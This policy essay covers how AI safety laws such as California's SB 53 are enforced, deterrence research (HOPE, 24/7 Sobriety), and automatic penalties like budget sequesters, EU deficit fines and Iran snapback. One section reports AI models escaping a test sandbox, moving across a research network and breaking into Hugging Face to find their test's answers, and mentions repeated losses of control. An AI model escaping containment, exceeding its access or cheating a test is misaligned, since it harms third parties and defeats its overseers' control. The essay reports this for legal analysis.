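The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. This secrecy is reasonable, since announcing an investigation can damage a company that has done nothing wrong. But when an office stays silent, outsiders can't tell whether it examined and rejected a complaint or never looked at it, so other developers learn nothing about how to interpret their own frameworks.

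Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He summed up the requirements as, basically, "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models could use one internal service to download software. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by KQED, they then did the following:

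1. They found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out.
2. They moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.
3. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test.
4. They broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other methods.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

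California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a safety evaluation. According to KQED, the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, said that a foreign state behind the same attack would probably face an indictment or sanctions. But laws against hacking generally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

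In August, fifteen states jointly asked OpenAI to account for the incident, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

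California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16. The state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of agents escaping, and had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

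The complaint's caption lists two older laws, not SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows the state to stop a public nuisance, which is something that endangers or obstructs the public. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. The state does accuse OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that those policies include the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework.

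The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for fines, but Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking fines of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation. The maximum per entity would be $200,000 if it counted 80 losses of control, or $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack. Even the larger sum would be modest for OpenAI, so an order to change its testing would probably matter more.

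An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Sharing the problem with other labs is a weak defense, but the complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed such escapes. If states mainly investigate incidents that companies disclose, companies may be able to lower their risk of being sued by not disclosing them.

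The threat of a court order may already have influenced OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it paused training its most capable models after that filing. According to Headwaters Wire, the pause lasted only six days, from September 25 to October 1. It began before any judge had ruled, but the timing doesn't prove that the filing caused it.

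### Lawsuits by private groups

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups rely on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

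They too invoke the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies have created a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
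- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

The nonprofits are in effect asking a judge to create several absolute prohibitions from a general law on business conduct. No legislature has clearly banned the development of superintelligence, so this part of the case looks harder to win than a claim about a specific cyberattack.

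Private groups also have narrower rights than the state:

| Legal route | Who can sue | What they can seek |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law, as a public authority | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | Court orders and fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law, as a private party | People and groups that lost money or property because of the practice | Court orders and the return of money, but no fines |

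In 2004, California voters added the requirement that plaintiffs must have lost money or property, in order to stop abusive lawsuits. In 2023, the state's supreme court ruled that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting its own resources to counter the practice. The nonprofits may therefore be able to sue even though no AI system has attacked them, but they will probably have to show how they spent the money.

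Private enforcement keeps a prohibition from depending on one elected official. It can be powerful if a legislature lets nearly anyone sue for a fixed minimum sum, as Texas did with abortion. California's Unfair Competition Law is weaker, partly because judges have wide discretion over whether to issue an order. A judge asked to halt the work of five of the world's most valuable AI developers will surely consider the consequences when deciding.

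Private plaintiffs also don't have to agree on priorities. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies could therefore be sued both by people who want them to stop and by people who object to their slowing down together. A public authority can at least decide which danger is more urgent.

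### The case for letting authorities choose

The Supreme Court's main argument in *Heckler* was that agencies have limited resources. That argument applies well to the EU's bans, which cover employers, schools, police forces and shops in 27 countries. No authority could check them all, and one that spent its time on trivial complaints would miss serious breaches. The argument is weaker for SB 53 because only a handful of companies are large enough to come under its main duties, so the attorney general's staff could read every framework and compare it with every major release. The state's account of its subpoenas to OpenAI suggests that getting evidence from a company that resists may take far more work.

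Discretion also lets an authority keep a penalty in proportion to the breach. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about a German savings bank whose employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her and reported the breach to the data protection authority, which decided not to penalize the bank. The customer wanted the bank fined, but the court held that an authority need not impose a fine when one isn't necessary, for example because the organization has already fixed the problem.

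An automatic fine in that case would have punished a bank for reporting its own mistake, and other banks might have decided not to report theirs. OpenAI makes a somewhat similar argument when it points to its reports and new safeguards. But if the state is right about 80 losses of control, OpenAI had a repeated problem and many opportunities to fix it.

An authority with discretion can drop a case when it learns that the accusation was wrong. If OpenAI's reading of its framework was correct, an automatic fine for GPT-5.3-Codex would have punished a company that had complied. The attorney general could keep this discretion but publicly explain why he declined to act on a complaint like this one, which would tell other companies how he interprets the law. Explanations would also make it harder for him to treat similar cases differently, though they would take time and might reveal confidential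 information.

Discretion is particularly valuable when lawmakers did not anticipate a danger. SB 53 did not require developers to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but Bonta could still investigate it and sue under laws written long before AI agents existed. An automatic penalty for each reportable incident would not have applied to the attack.

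## What experiments show about certain and swift penalties

When an authority can choose which breaches to pursue, every company can hope that it will overlook theirs. Criminologists have studied for decades how much this kind of hope matters, though mostly among drivers, drug users and people on probation.

People often confuse the severity, certainty and swiftness of a penalty. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin defines severity as how unpleasant the penalty is, certainty as the chance that it follows a breach, and swiftness, which he calls immediacy, as the time between the breach and the penalty. A driver who speeds past a roadside camera is almost certain to be fined, but the fine is mild and may take weeks to arrive.

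### Getting caught matters more than a long sentence

Making long sentences longer seems to deter few people. Young offenders in Florida face much harsher courts from their eighteenth birthday, yet Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law had a somewhat larger effect. People one conviction away from 25 years to life had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people who were not. Even so, the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

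Police presence has a clearer effect. After German occupiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which patrols do little to prevent, changed less. In a later experiment, police doubled their patrols at randomly chosen trouble spots, and calls about crime there fell by 6 to 13 percent.

Nagin concludes that certainty deters more than severity, but he notes that nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of being caught, not the chance that a caught offender is then charged, convicted and sent to prison. This matters for automatic penalties because, in the formula for expected punishment, the evidence supports raising p, the chance of detection, whereas an automatic penalty raises q, the chance of a penalty after detection.

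An experiment in New Jersey comes closer to testing q. Its subjects were 198 probationers who owed fines or other court-ordered payments and seemed able to pay. Probation officers already knew who hadn't paid but seldom did anything about it. Of the probationers who received a formal notice threatening jail, 39 percent paid in full, compared with 13 percent of those whom the officers treated as usual. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin takes the name as a reminder that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant.

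Swiftness has received less attention, partly because it is hard to measure. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it between certainty and severity. Nagin is more cautious because even the theory is ambiguous. Most people would rather pay a fine later, but some would rather get a jail term over with. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (2024) compares speeding tickets sent after shorter and longer delays, which were partly random. When a ticket went out at least four weeks late, the share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7 to 9 percent. This finding is about paying fines, though, and drivers who pay late may still slow down.

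Dušek and Traxler (2022), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed-camera records to follow more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of re-offending by 70 percent. Higher fines had little additional effect. Drivers probably learned from the ticket that someone was acting on the cameras' measurements.

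### Hawaii's HOPE program

Probation lets an offender stay out of prison under supervision, on conditions such as not using drugs. In Honolulu in the early 2000s, probationers could fail or miss as many as ten drug tests before anyone told the court. Punishment was neither certain nor swift, but it could be severe, since a judge who lost patience might send a probationer to prison for years.

In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started a program called Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which worked like this:

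1. A judge warned each probationer in open court that every violation would lead to jail.
2. The probationer called a hotline each morning to find out whether he had to take a drug test that day.
3. Officers arrested anyone who failed a test on the spot, and the police went looking for anyone who missed one.
4. A judge held a hearing about two days later and usually imposed a few days in jail, with longer stays for repeated violations.

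The warning included a narrow exception. A probationer whose child was in the emergency room could reschedule an appointment, but had to bring proof.

Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, randomly assigned 330 probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. Over the next year, HOPE probationers failed 13 percent of their drug tests on average, compared with 46 percent for those on ordinary probation. Police arrested 21 percent of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47 percent of the other group. Although HOPE sent people to jail for every violation, its probationers' sentences totaled 138 days of incarceration on average, compared with 267 for the others, because far fewer HOPE probationers went to prison.

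HOPE let judges choose how long each jail stay lasted, and at first their choices differed a good deal. They became more consistent after learning that longer stays did not reduce later violations. Discretion over severity therefore seems to have done little harm as long as some penalty followed every violation.

The trial can't show which part of the program mattered most, because HOPE raised the chance of detection by making tests random and also made punishment after a failed test quicker and more certain.

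### The replication that found little benefit

By 2016 there had been at least 160 replications of HOPE in the United States, according to *Project HOPE* (2016). The Justice Department also paid for a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, report what happened to its 1,504 participants:

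| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |

These differences are small, and two of the three favor ordinary probation. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) notes that a separate randomized trial in Delaware had similar results. A longer follow-up in Hawaii also found weaker effects than the first one. HOPE probationers still returned to prison less often, but they were about as likely as the other group to have faced a new charge (42 and 47 percent).

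Poor execution probably doesn't explain the four-site results. The sites struggled to hold hearings within three days, but they held three quarters of them within a week. They also punished violations much more consistently than ordinary probation did. Under HOPE, 2,217 violations led straight to jail, and 815 were followed by another violation first. Under ordinary probation, 737 led straight to jail, and 1,541 were followed by another violation first.

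Lattimore and colleagues think the comparison group may partly explain the disappointing results. In two sites, ordinary probation already had revocation rates of only 9 and 13 percent, so HOPE had little room to improve on it. In one site, probation officers could already impose short jail stays. The threat of revocation was also weaker in some places. Alm's model warning mentions 5, 10 or 20 years in prison for probationers who keep violating the rules, but in at least two replication sites, revocation could mean as little as 90 days.

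Alm objected that HOPE assumed a strong rehabilitation program and was never only about sanctions. Lattimore and colleagues reply that the Justice Department had asked the sites for a program built around sanctions, and that the sites had added it to ordinary practices that already included treatment referrals. If Alm is right, certain and swift penalties achieve much less by themselves than the first trial suggested.

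A credible threat can also fail to deter people who aren't thinking about it. HOPE probationers knew the rules and knew that jail would follow a violation, but most said in interviews that they hadn't thought much about punishment before breaking a rule.

The replication did change some behavior. HOPE probationers missed fewer appointments, were more likely to pay their fees, and did better on drug tests that the researchers ran themselves. These are mostly things that HOPE checked closely. It did much less to help the police catch a probationer who stole a car, which may be why arrests hardly fell. The extra enforcement was also expensive. HOPE probationers spent an average of 47 days in jail, compared with 33 for the others, and some lost jobs because they had to report for tests so often.

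### Two breath tests a day in South Dakota

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety program, which began in 2005, applies the same idea to alcohol. People arrested for or convicted of alcohol-related offenses take a breath test twice a day or wear a bracelet that detects drinking. Anyone who fails goes to jail at once, usually for a day or two. Participants have to pay for their own tests, according to CrimeSolutions' *South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety Project*, a profile from the US Justice Department.

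Kilmer and colleagues compared changes between 2001 and 2010 in counties that had adopted the program with changes in counties that had not. They estimated that the program reduced repeat arrests for drunk driving by 12 percent. Arrests for domestic violence also fell.

The program had no significant effect on first arrests for drunk driving. That makes the main result more believable, because a general decline in drinking or policing would probably have reduced first arrests too. It also suggests that the program worked by monitoring its participants and did little to deter other people. Counties did not join at random, so those that joined early may have differed in other ways. Stephanie Amiotte, a legal director at the American Civil Liberties Union, told South Dakota News Watch that jailing people and charging them money they don't have is a poor way to treat a substance-abuse problem.

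### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty that is certain but too small can make a problem worse. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of counting late parents, six centers began charging 10 shekels for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. The number of late parents rose significantly in the centers with the fine and did not fall after they abolished the fine.

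One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they were buying. A parent who values an extra half hour at 30 shekels, but would feel guilt equivalent to losing 40, comes on time. If a 10-shekel fine removes the guilt, she comes late, because the new penalty is explicit and certain but smaller than the guilt it replaced.

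Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty can change what people know. Parents may have wondered whether a center would eventually refuse to take their child, then learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was mild. Either explanation could account for why abolishing the fine didn't restore the old behavior.

A French city got the opposite result when it fined parents for lateness. It set higher fines for longer delays and for parents with higher incomes, explained the trouble lateness caused the staff, and could exclude a child as a last resort.

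If a fine is known and affordable, companies may weigh it against the benefits of a violation, which is the kind of calculation an absolute prohibition rules out. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Even if the state imposed the fine every time, the company might add it to the budget. A penalty scaled to revenue would be harder to absorb.

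### From probationers to companies and states

The programs that worked relied on cheap tests that officials could repeat every day or every week. A failed breath test is hard to dispute, and judges were willing to impose a few days in jail repeatedly. Officials often hesitate to use harsher penalties. In the late eighteenth century, for example, British courts sentenced people to death fairly often, but the authorities seldom carried out the sentences.

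A clear rule soon loses its effect if hardly anyone checks compliance. In October 1967, Britain made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08 percent alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries dropped noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but most of the improvement disappeared within a few years. The most likely reason is that publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of getting caught, and they gradually learned that it was lower. In 1970, police gave only one breath test for every two million miles driven. A mandatory sentence would not have made detection more likely.

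Swiftness may matter less for AI developers than for probationers, and severity may matter more. Hawken and Kleiman argued that HOPE suited its participants because crime attracts impulsive people, who respond better to a mild penalty tomorrow than to a possible prison term years away. A company with lawyers and a five-year plan can take a distant fine into account. The evidence that severity has little effect comes largely from adding years to long prison sentences, so it gives little reason to think a company would treat a $1 billion fine like a $1 million one.

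Swift penalties are also harder to arrange for companies. A court can jail a probationer within days because his freedom already depends on following the rules, whereas a company can usually contest a fine for years. HOPE participants could learn from small violations that the threat was real, but a developer may cross a particular capability threshold only once. No test for dangerous capabilities is as cheap or conclusive as a breath test. The results probably apply best to routine duties, such as publishing a safety report by a deadline, because these come up often and outsiders can easily check them.

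The comparison with states is even weaker, because a government that punishes another state usually harms itself too, while a judge who jails a probationer for two days loses almost nothing and can rely on the police to carry out the order. None of these trials tested whether enforcers will keep imposing a penalty that seriously hurts them too.

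## Penalties that are triggered automatically

Legislators and diplomats sometimes know in advance that they will be reluctant to impose a penalty that hurts them too. A few times they have responded by making the penalty automatic. Four such arrangements differ in what sets off the penalty and in who can prevent it:

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who makes the determination | What stops the penalty |
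|---|---|---|---|
| US budget cuts | A projected deficit above a target or, in later versions, new laws that add to the deficit | At first the head of Congress's audit agency, later the president's budget office | A new law |
| EU deficit fines | A government's failure to take effective action against its deficit | The member governments' finance ministers | A large majority of the ministers, or a Commission recommendation to cancel that they let stand |
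| US coup clause | A military coup against an elected leader | The State Department | A new law or, since late 2022, a waiver |
| Iran "snapback" | A complaint that Iran has seriously broken the 2015 nuclear deal | Any state that is party to the deal | A Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto |

### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings cuts

In fiscal year 1985 the US government ran a deficit of $212 billion, or 5.1 percent of GDP. Congress and President Ronald Reagan could not agree on what to cut, so they agreed on a penalty for missing future targets. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the maximum (by more than $10 billion in most years), the president had to order a sequester, an across-the-board cut split equally between defense and other programs.

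Congress exempted Social Security and many programs for poor people, so the remaining programs would have faced larger cuts. Phil Gramm later testified that he never wanted to set off a sequester. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), he wanted to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action".

The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) each estimated how large the deficit would be. The Comptroller General, who ran Congress's audit agency, reviewed both estimates and decided how much to cut, and the president had to order exactly those cuts.

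In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the Comptroller General would be exercising his own judgment about the deficit estimates, not just doing arithmetic. That made him an official carrying out the law, and the Constitution does not let Congress keep the power to remove such an official. The Court therefore struck down his role. Congress voted to keep the first year's cuts anyway, and in 1987 it gave the job of determining the deficit to the director of the Office of Management and Budget. This replaced a fairly independent official with one who worked for the president, one of the politicians the law was meant to constrain.

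Congress raised the targets in the same 1987 law. All amounts in this table are in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | 1985 target | 1987 target | Actual deficit | Automatic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221 | 11.7, kept in full |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 | None |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 | 20.0, replaced by a budget deal after two months |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 | None |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 | 16.1, later reduced to about 4.6 |
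| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 | About 83 due, until Congress replaced the targets |

*Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) provides most of the details of the cuts. The government missed the target every year, including the years with no cuts, because the penalty depended on the projected deficit and there was no penalty if the forecast turned out to be wrong. Reischauer (1991), then CBO director, told Congress that optimistic assumptions and creative accounting had helped politicians "pretend" in 1989 that the 1990 deficit would be close to $100 billion. The actual deficit was more than twice that, though a recession and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks also contributed.

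Politicians also moved payments between years. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the government had made some payments early, including crop supports for farmers, so that they fell in fiscal 1989, whose deficit no longer counted. This took $4 billion off the measured deficit for 1990 without saving any money. Congressman Robert Matsui complained, "We set up targets we know we can't meet".

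The threat had its greatest effect in 1990, when the law called for cutting roughly a third from every program that wasn't exempt. Reischauer thought this helped keep negotiators talking from May to September. Their agreement included measures to reduce deficits by nearly $500 billion over five years and replaced the fixed targets.

The new system, the Budget Enforcement Act, held Congress responsible for the laws it passed rather than for the size of the deficit, which also depends on recessions. It capped annual spending on most agencies and introduced a pay-as-you-go rule, or PAYGO, under which new tax and benefit laws could not, taken together, increase the deficit. The only cut under the new system that Congress allowed to stand came in 1991, after legislators accidentally exceeded a cap. It took $13 from every million dollars in the affected accounts, saving $1.4 million in total.

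Congress mostly kept to these rules while deficits were high. After the budget reached a surplus in 1998, helped by a strong economy, legislators used the exceptions more freely. They classified $4.5 billion for the 2000 census as emergency spending, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years. In December 2002 they set the remaining PAYGO balances to zero, which prevented any automatic cuts through 2006.

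### Cancelling the cuts before they fall

Congress revived PAYGO in 2010. OMB keeps two scorecards, which record the average yearly cost of new laws over five and ten years. Laws that add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten would appear as $2 billion a year on the first scorecard and $4 billion on the second. If either shows a net cost at the end of a session, the president has to order enough cuts to cover the larger figure.

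No president has ever had to order the automatic cuts required by the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) lists 82 laws between 2010 and 2025 whose costs Congress left at least partly off the scorecards. These exclusions removed $10.2 trillion from the ten-year scorecard. Five further laws set the balances to zero, which removed another $6.8 trillion. The first of the five, in 2018, erased a credit, so Congress has not used this power only to avoid cuts. But the two most recent, passed in December 2024 and November 2025, account for nearly all of the $6.8 trillion.

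The 2025 case shows how legislators can cancel a penalty even when this is meant to be difficult. Republicans had passed a large tax and spending law under a procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. CBO (2025) estimated that the law would trigger automatic cuts of $415 billion in fiscal 2026. Medicare cuts were capped at 4 percent, or about $45 billion, so the remaining $370 billion would have had to come from other programs.

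Cancelling the cuts took 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed some Democrats. They put the cancellation into the bill that ended a long government shutdown. Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Center Square that this was "all about getting those 60 votes", according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*. The requirement gave the minority some power, but few Democrats wanted Medicare cut either.

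Congress has let other automatic cuts take effect. In 2011 it threatened itself with cuts to defense and domestic programs if a special committee failed to agree on a plan to reduce deficits. The committee failed, and after a two-month delay, cuts of about $85 billion began in March 2013. Republicans wanted to replace them with other spending cuts and Democrats wanted to include tax increases, so neither side could pass its alternative. Congress reduced the cuts in later years, but only after the two parties negotiated over what would replace them.

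Congress has even lengthened part of that penalty. The 2011 law imposed automatic cuts on some benefit programs, including 2 percent on most Medicare payments, until 2021. OMB (2025) lists a series of laws that extended these cuts, first to 2023 and eventually to 2029 and beyond. Legislators could count each extension as a saving and spend the money on something else. In 2014, for example, they reversed an unpopular cut to military pensions and covered the cost by extending the automatic cuts by a year. The penalty survived because the legislators who could have repealed it found it useful, although they suspended the Medicare cut for almost two years during the pandemic.

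### The European Union's deficit fines

EU governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors them and recommends action, but the Council, where the governments' own ministers vote, makes most of the decisions. Originally, ministers had to vote for each step toward a fine.

By 2003 France and Germany had both exceeded the limit, and the Commission asked the ministers to find that neither country had done enough. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The ministers declined to adopt the findings, put both procedures on hold and accepted new promises.

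The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the procedures and change their earlier recommendations. But the judges rejected the Commission's complaint that the ministers had failed to adopt the next step. The ministers could therefore still stop a procedure by not voting for it, even though they could not suspend it in a way the rules did not provide for. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

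After the euro crisis, they tried to make fines harder to avoid. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) set out this sequence for countries that use the euro:

1. The ministers decide that a government has not taken effective action to correct its deficit.
2. Within 20 days, the Commission must recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of the country's GDP.
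3. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority, meaning a large weighted majority, of the ministers rejects it within 10 days.

If the ministers did nothing, a fine now followed, much as delay under preclearance had kept a new voting rule from taking effect. But the Commission could recommend cancelling the fine because of exceptional economic circumstances or because the government had submitted a "reasoned request".

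The first real test came in July 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. Portugal faced a fine of about €359 million. It asked the Commission to set the amount at zero, citing its earlier budget cuts, its plans for the next year, and the uncertainty after Britain's vote to leave the EU.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) rejected much of this, finding that Portugal had suffered no severe downturn during the period and that the fine was too small to prevent the country from correcting its deficit. It cancelled the fine anyway, mainly because of Portugal's past efforts and new commitments. The Portugal News reported that the Commission's decision not to impose a fine took effect automatically because no qualified majority of ministers opposed it within 10 days. That voting rule was designed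 to keep reluctant ministers from blocking fines.

The decision looks better in hindsight, because Portugal's deficit fell below 3 percent that same year and the country left the procedure in 2017. A fine would have punished a government that was about to comply, though it might also have influenced other governments.

France received three extensions between 2009 and 2015. In 2016, when an interviewer asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, about the leniency, he answered, "because it is France". By late November 2026, no government had paid a fine for an excessive deficit. Spain and Austria did pay fines, of about €19 million and €27 million, because regional authorities had misreported their figures. Those fines depended on whether somebody had supplied false data, which is much easier to settle than whether a government has tried hard enough.

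Bulgaria may become the first country to pay a fine for an excessive deficit. Its deficit was 3.5 percent of GDP in 2025, but an escape clause for defense spending brought it within the limit, according to The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026). The Commission forecast a deficit of 4.1 percent for 2026, and ministers opened a procedure in July, according to Barcos's *El Ecofin abre un procedimiento por déficit excesivo a Bulgaria* (2026). On November 24, the Commission recommended that the ministers find that Bulgaria had taken no effective action and fine it. The proposed fine is 0.02 percent of GDP, or about €25 million, according to СЕГА's *ЕК иска България да бъде глобена заради бюджетния свръхдефицит* (2026). The rate set in 2011 was 0.2 percent, ten times as high.

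Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, called the proposed fine unfair because other countries were also failing to reduce their deficits, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). ACTMedia's *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case* (2026) reported that the Commission suspended the procedures against eight other countries, including France and Italy, the day it proposed the fine. Germany avoided a procedure through an exemption, according to УНН's *ЄС пригрозив Німеччині та Франції санкціями через надмірний дефіцит бюджету* (2026). The Commission normally suspends a procedure when it thinks a government is keeping to its agreed spending path, so it may have treated Bulgaria differently because Bulgaria acted differently. Still, the first country to face a fine under the new rules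 is one of the smaller ones, and the fine is small enough for ministers to approve fairly easily.

### The coup that the United States did not name

Since the mid-1980s, Congress has prohibited most aid to the government of any country where the military has deposed the elected leader in a coup. Aid can resume once a democratically elected government takes office. For decades the president had no general power to waive the ban. But the law neither required anyone to decide whether a coup had taken place nor set a deadline for deciding.

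On July 3, 2013, the Egyptian army removed and detained President Mohamed Morsi, who had been elected the year before, and suspended the constitution. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid. It relied on Egypt to keep the peace with Israel and let American warships through the Suez Canal quickly.

Administration lawyers studied the matter for three weeks. The State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, then announced that the law did not require a formal determination and that "it is not in our national interest to make such a determination". The administration never denied that a coup had taken place, but by refusing to say whether one had, it avoided triggering the penalty without openly breaking the law.

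That October, after Egyptian security forces had killed hundreds of protesters, the administration held back fighter jets, tank parts and some cash. It released the weapons in 2015. Because it had made no finding of a coup, it could choose which aid to stop and when to restore it. Congress could have forced a decision but mostly did not want to. The Senate voted 86 to 13 in July 2013 to set aside a proposal to end the aid, and early in 2014 Congress passed a law that let aid to Egypt continue despite the coup clause.

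The State Department has applied the clause elsewhere. It took one day to determine that Myanmar's army had carried out a coup in February 2021, when the Myanmar government was receiving very little American aid. It took 76 days to make the same determination about Niger in 2023, where the United States had about 1,000 troops and an important drone base. Thailand, a treaty ally, lost a few million dollars in aid after its 2014 coup but kept most of its military cooperation with the United States. The department appears to decide faster when the United States has less to lose, although coups differ and a few cases can't prove this.

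The department also found that a coup had taken place in Niger, even though that meant giving up some programs. Congress had added a limited waiver about seven months before the coup, so officials could call it a coup without giving up every program. The waiver may have made an honest answer easier, though Niger's new rulers were also turning away from Washington by the time of the finding.

### Reversing the veto on Iran

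To impose sanctions, the UN Security Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto. When Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in 2015, Western governments expected that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. Resolution 2231, which lifted the existing sanctions, therefore arranged for the Council to vote on the opposite question:

1. A state that was party to the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance".
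2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If it did not, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions would return.

Under this procedure, called snapback, the United States, Britain or France could each veto a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, but Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. The complaining state did not have to prove its case to anyone before the 30 days began.

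The first attempt failed because of a dispute about who could complain. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed. The Council's presidents took no action on the complaint, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The American government announced that the sanctions had returned, but hardly any other government acted on it, and the next administration withdrew the claim.

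Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the American withdrawal. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the deal allowed 3.67 percent. Britain, France and Germany could have used snapback at any time but waited, hoping to save the deal. They notified the Council on August 28, 2025, about seven weeks before the power was due to expire on October 18. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

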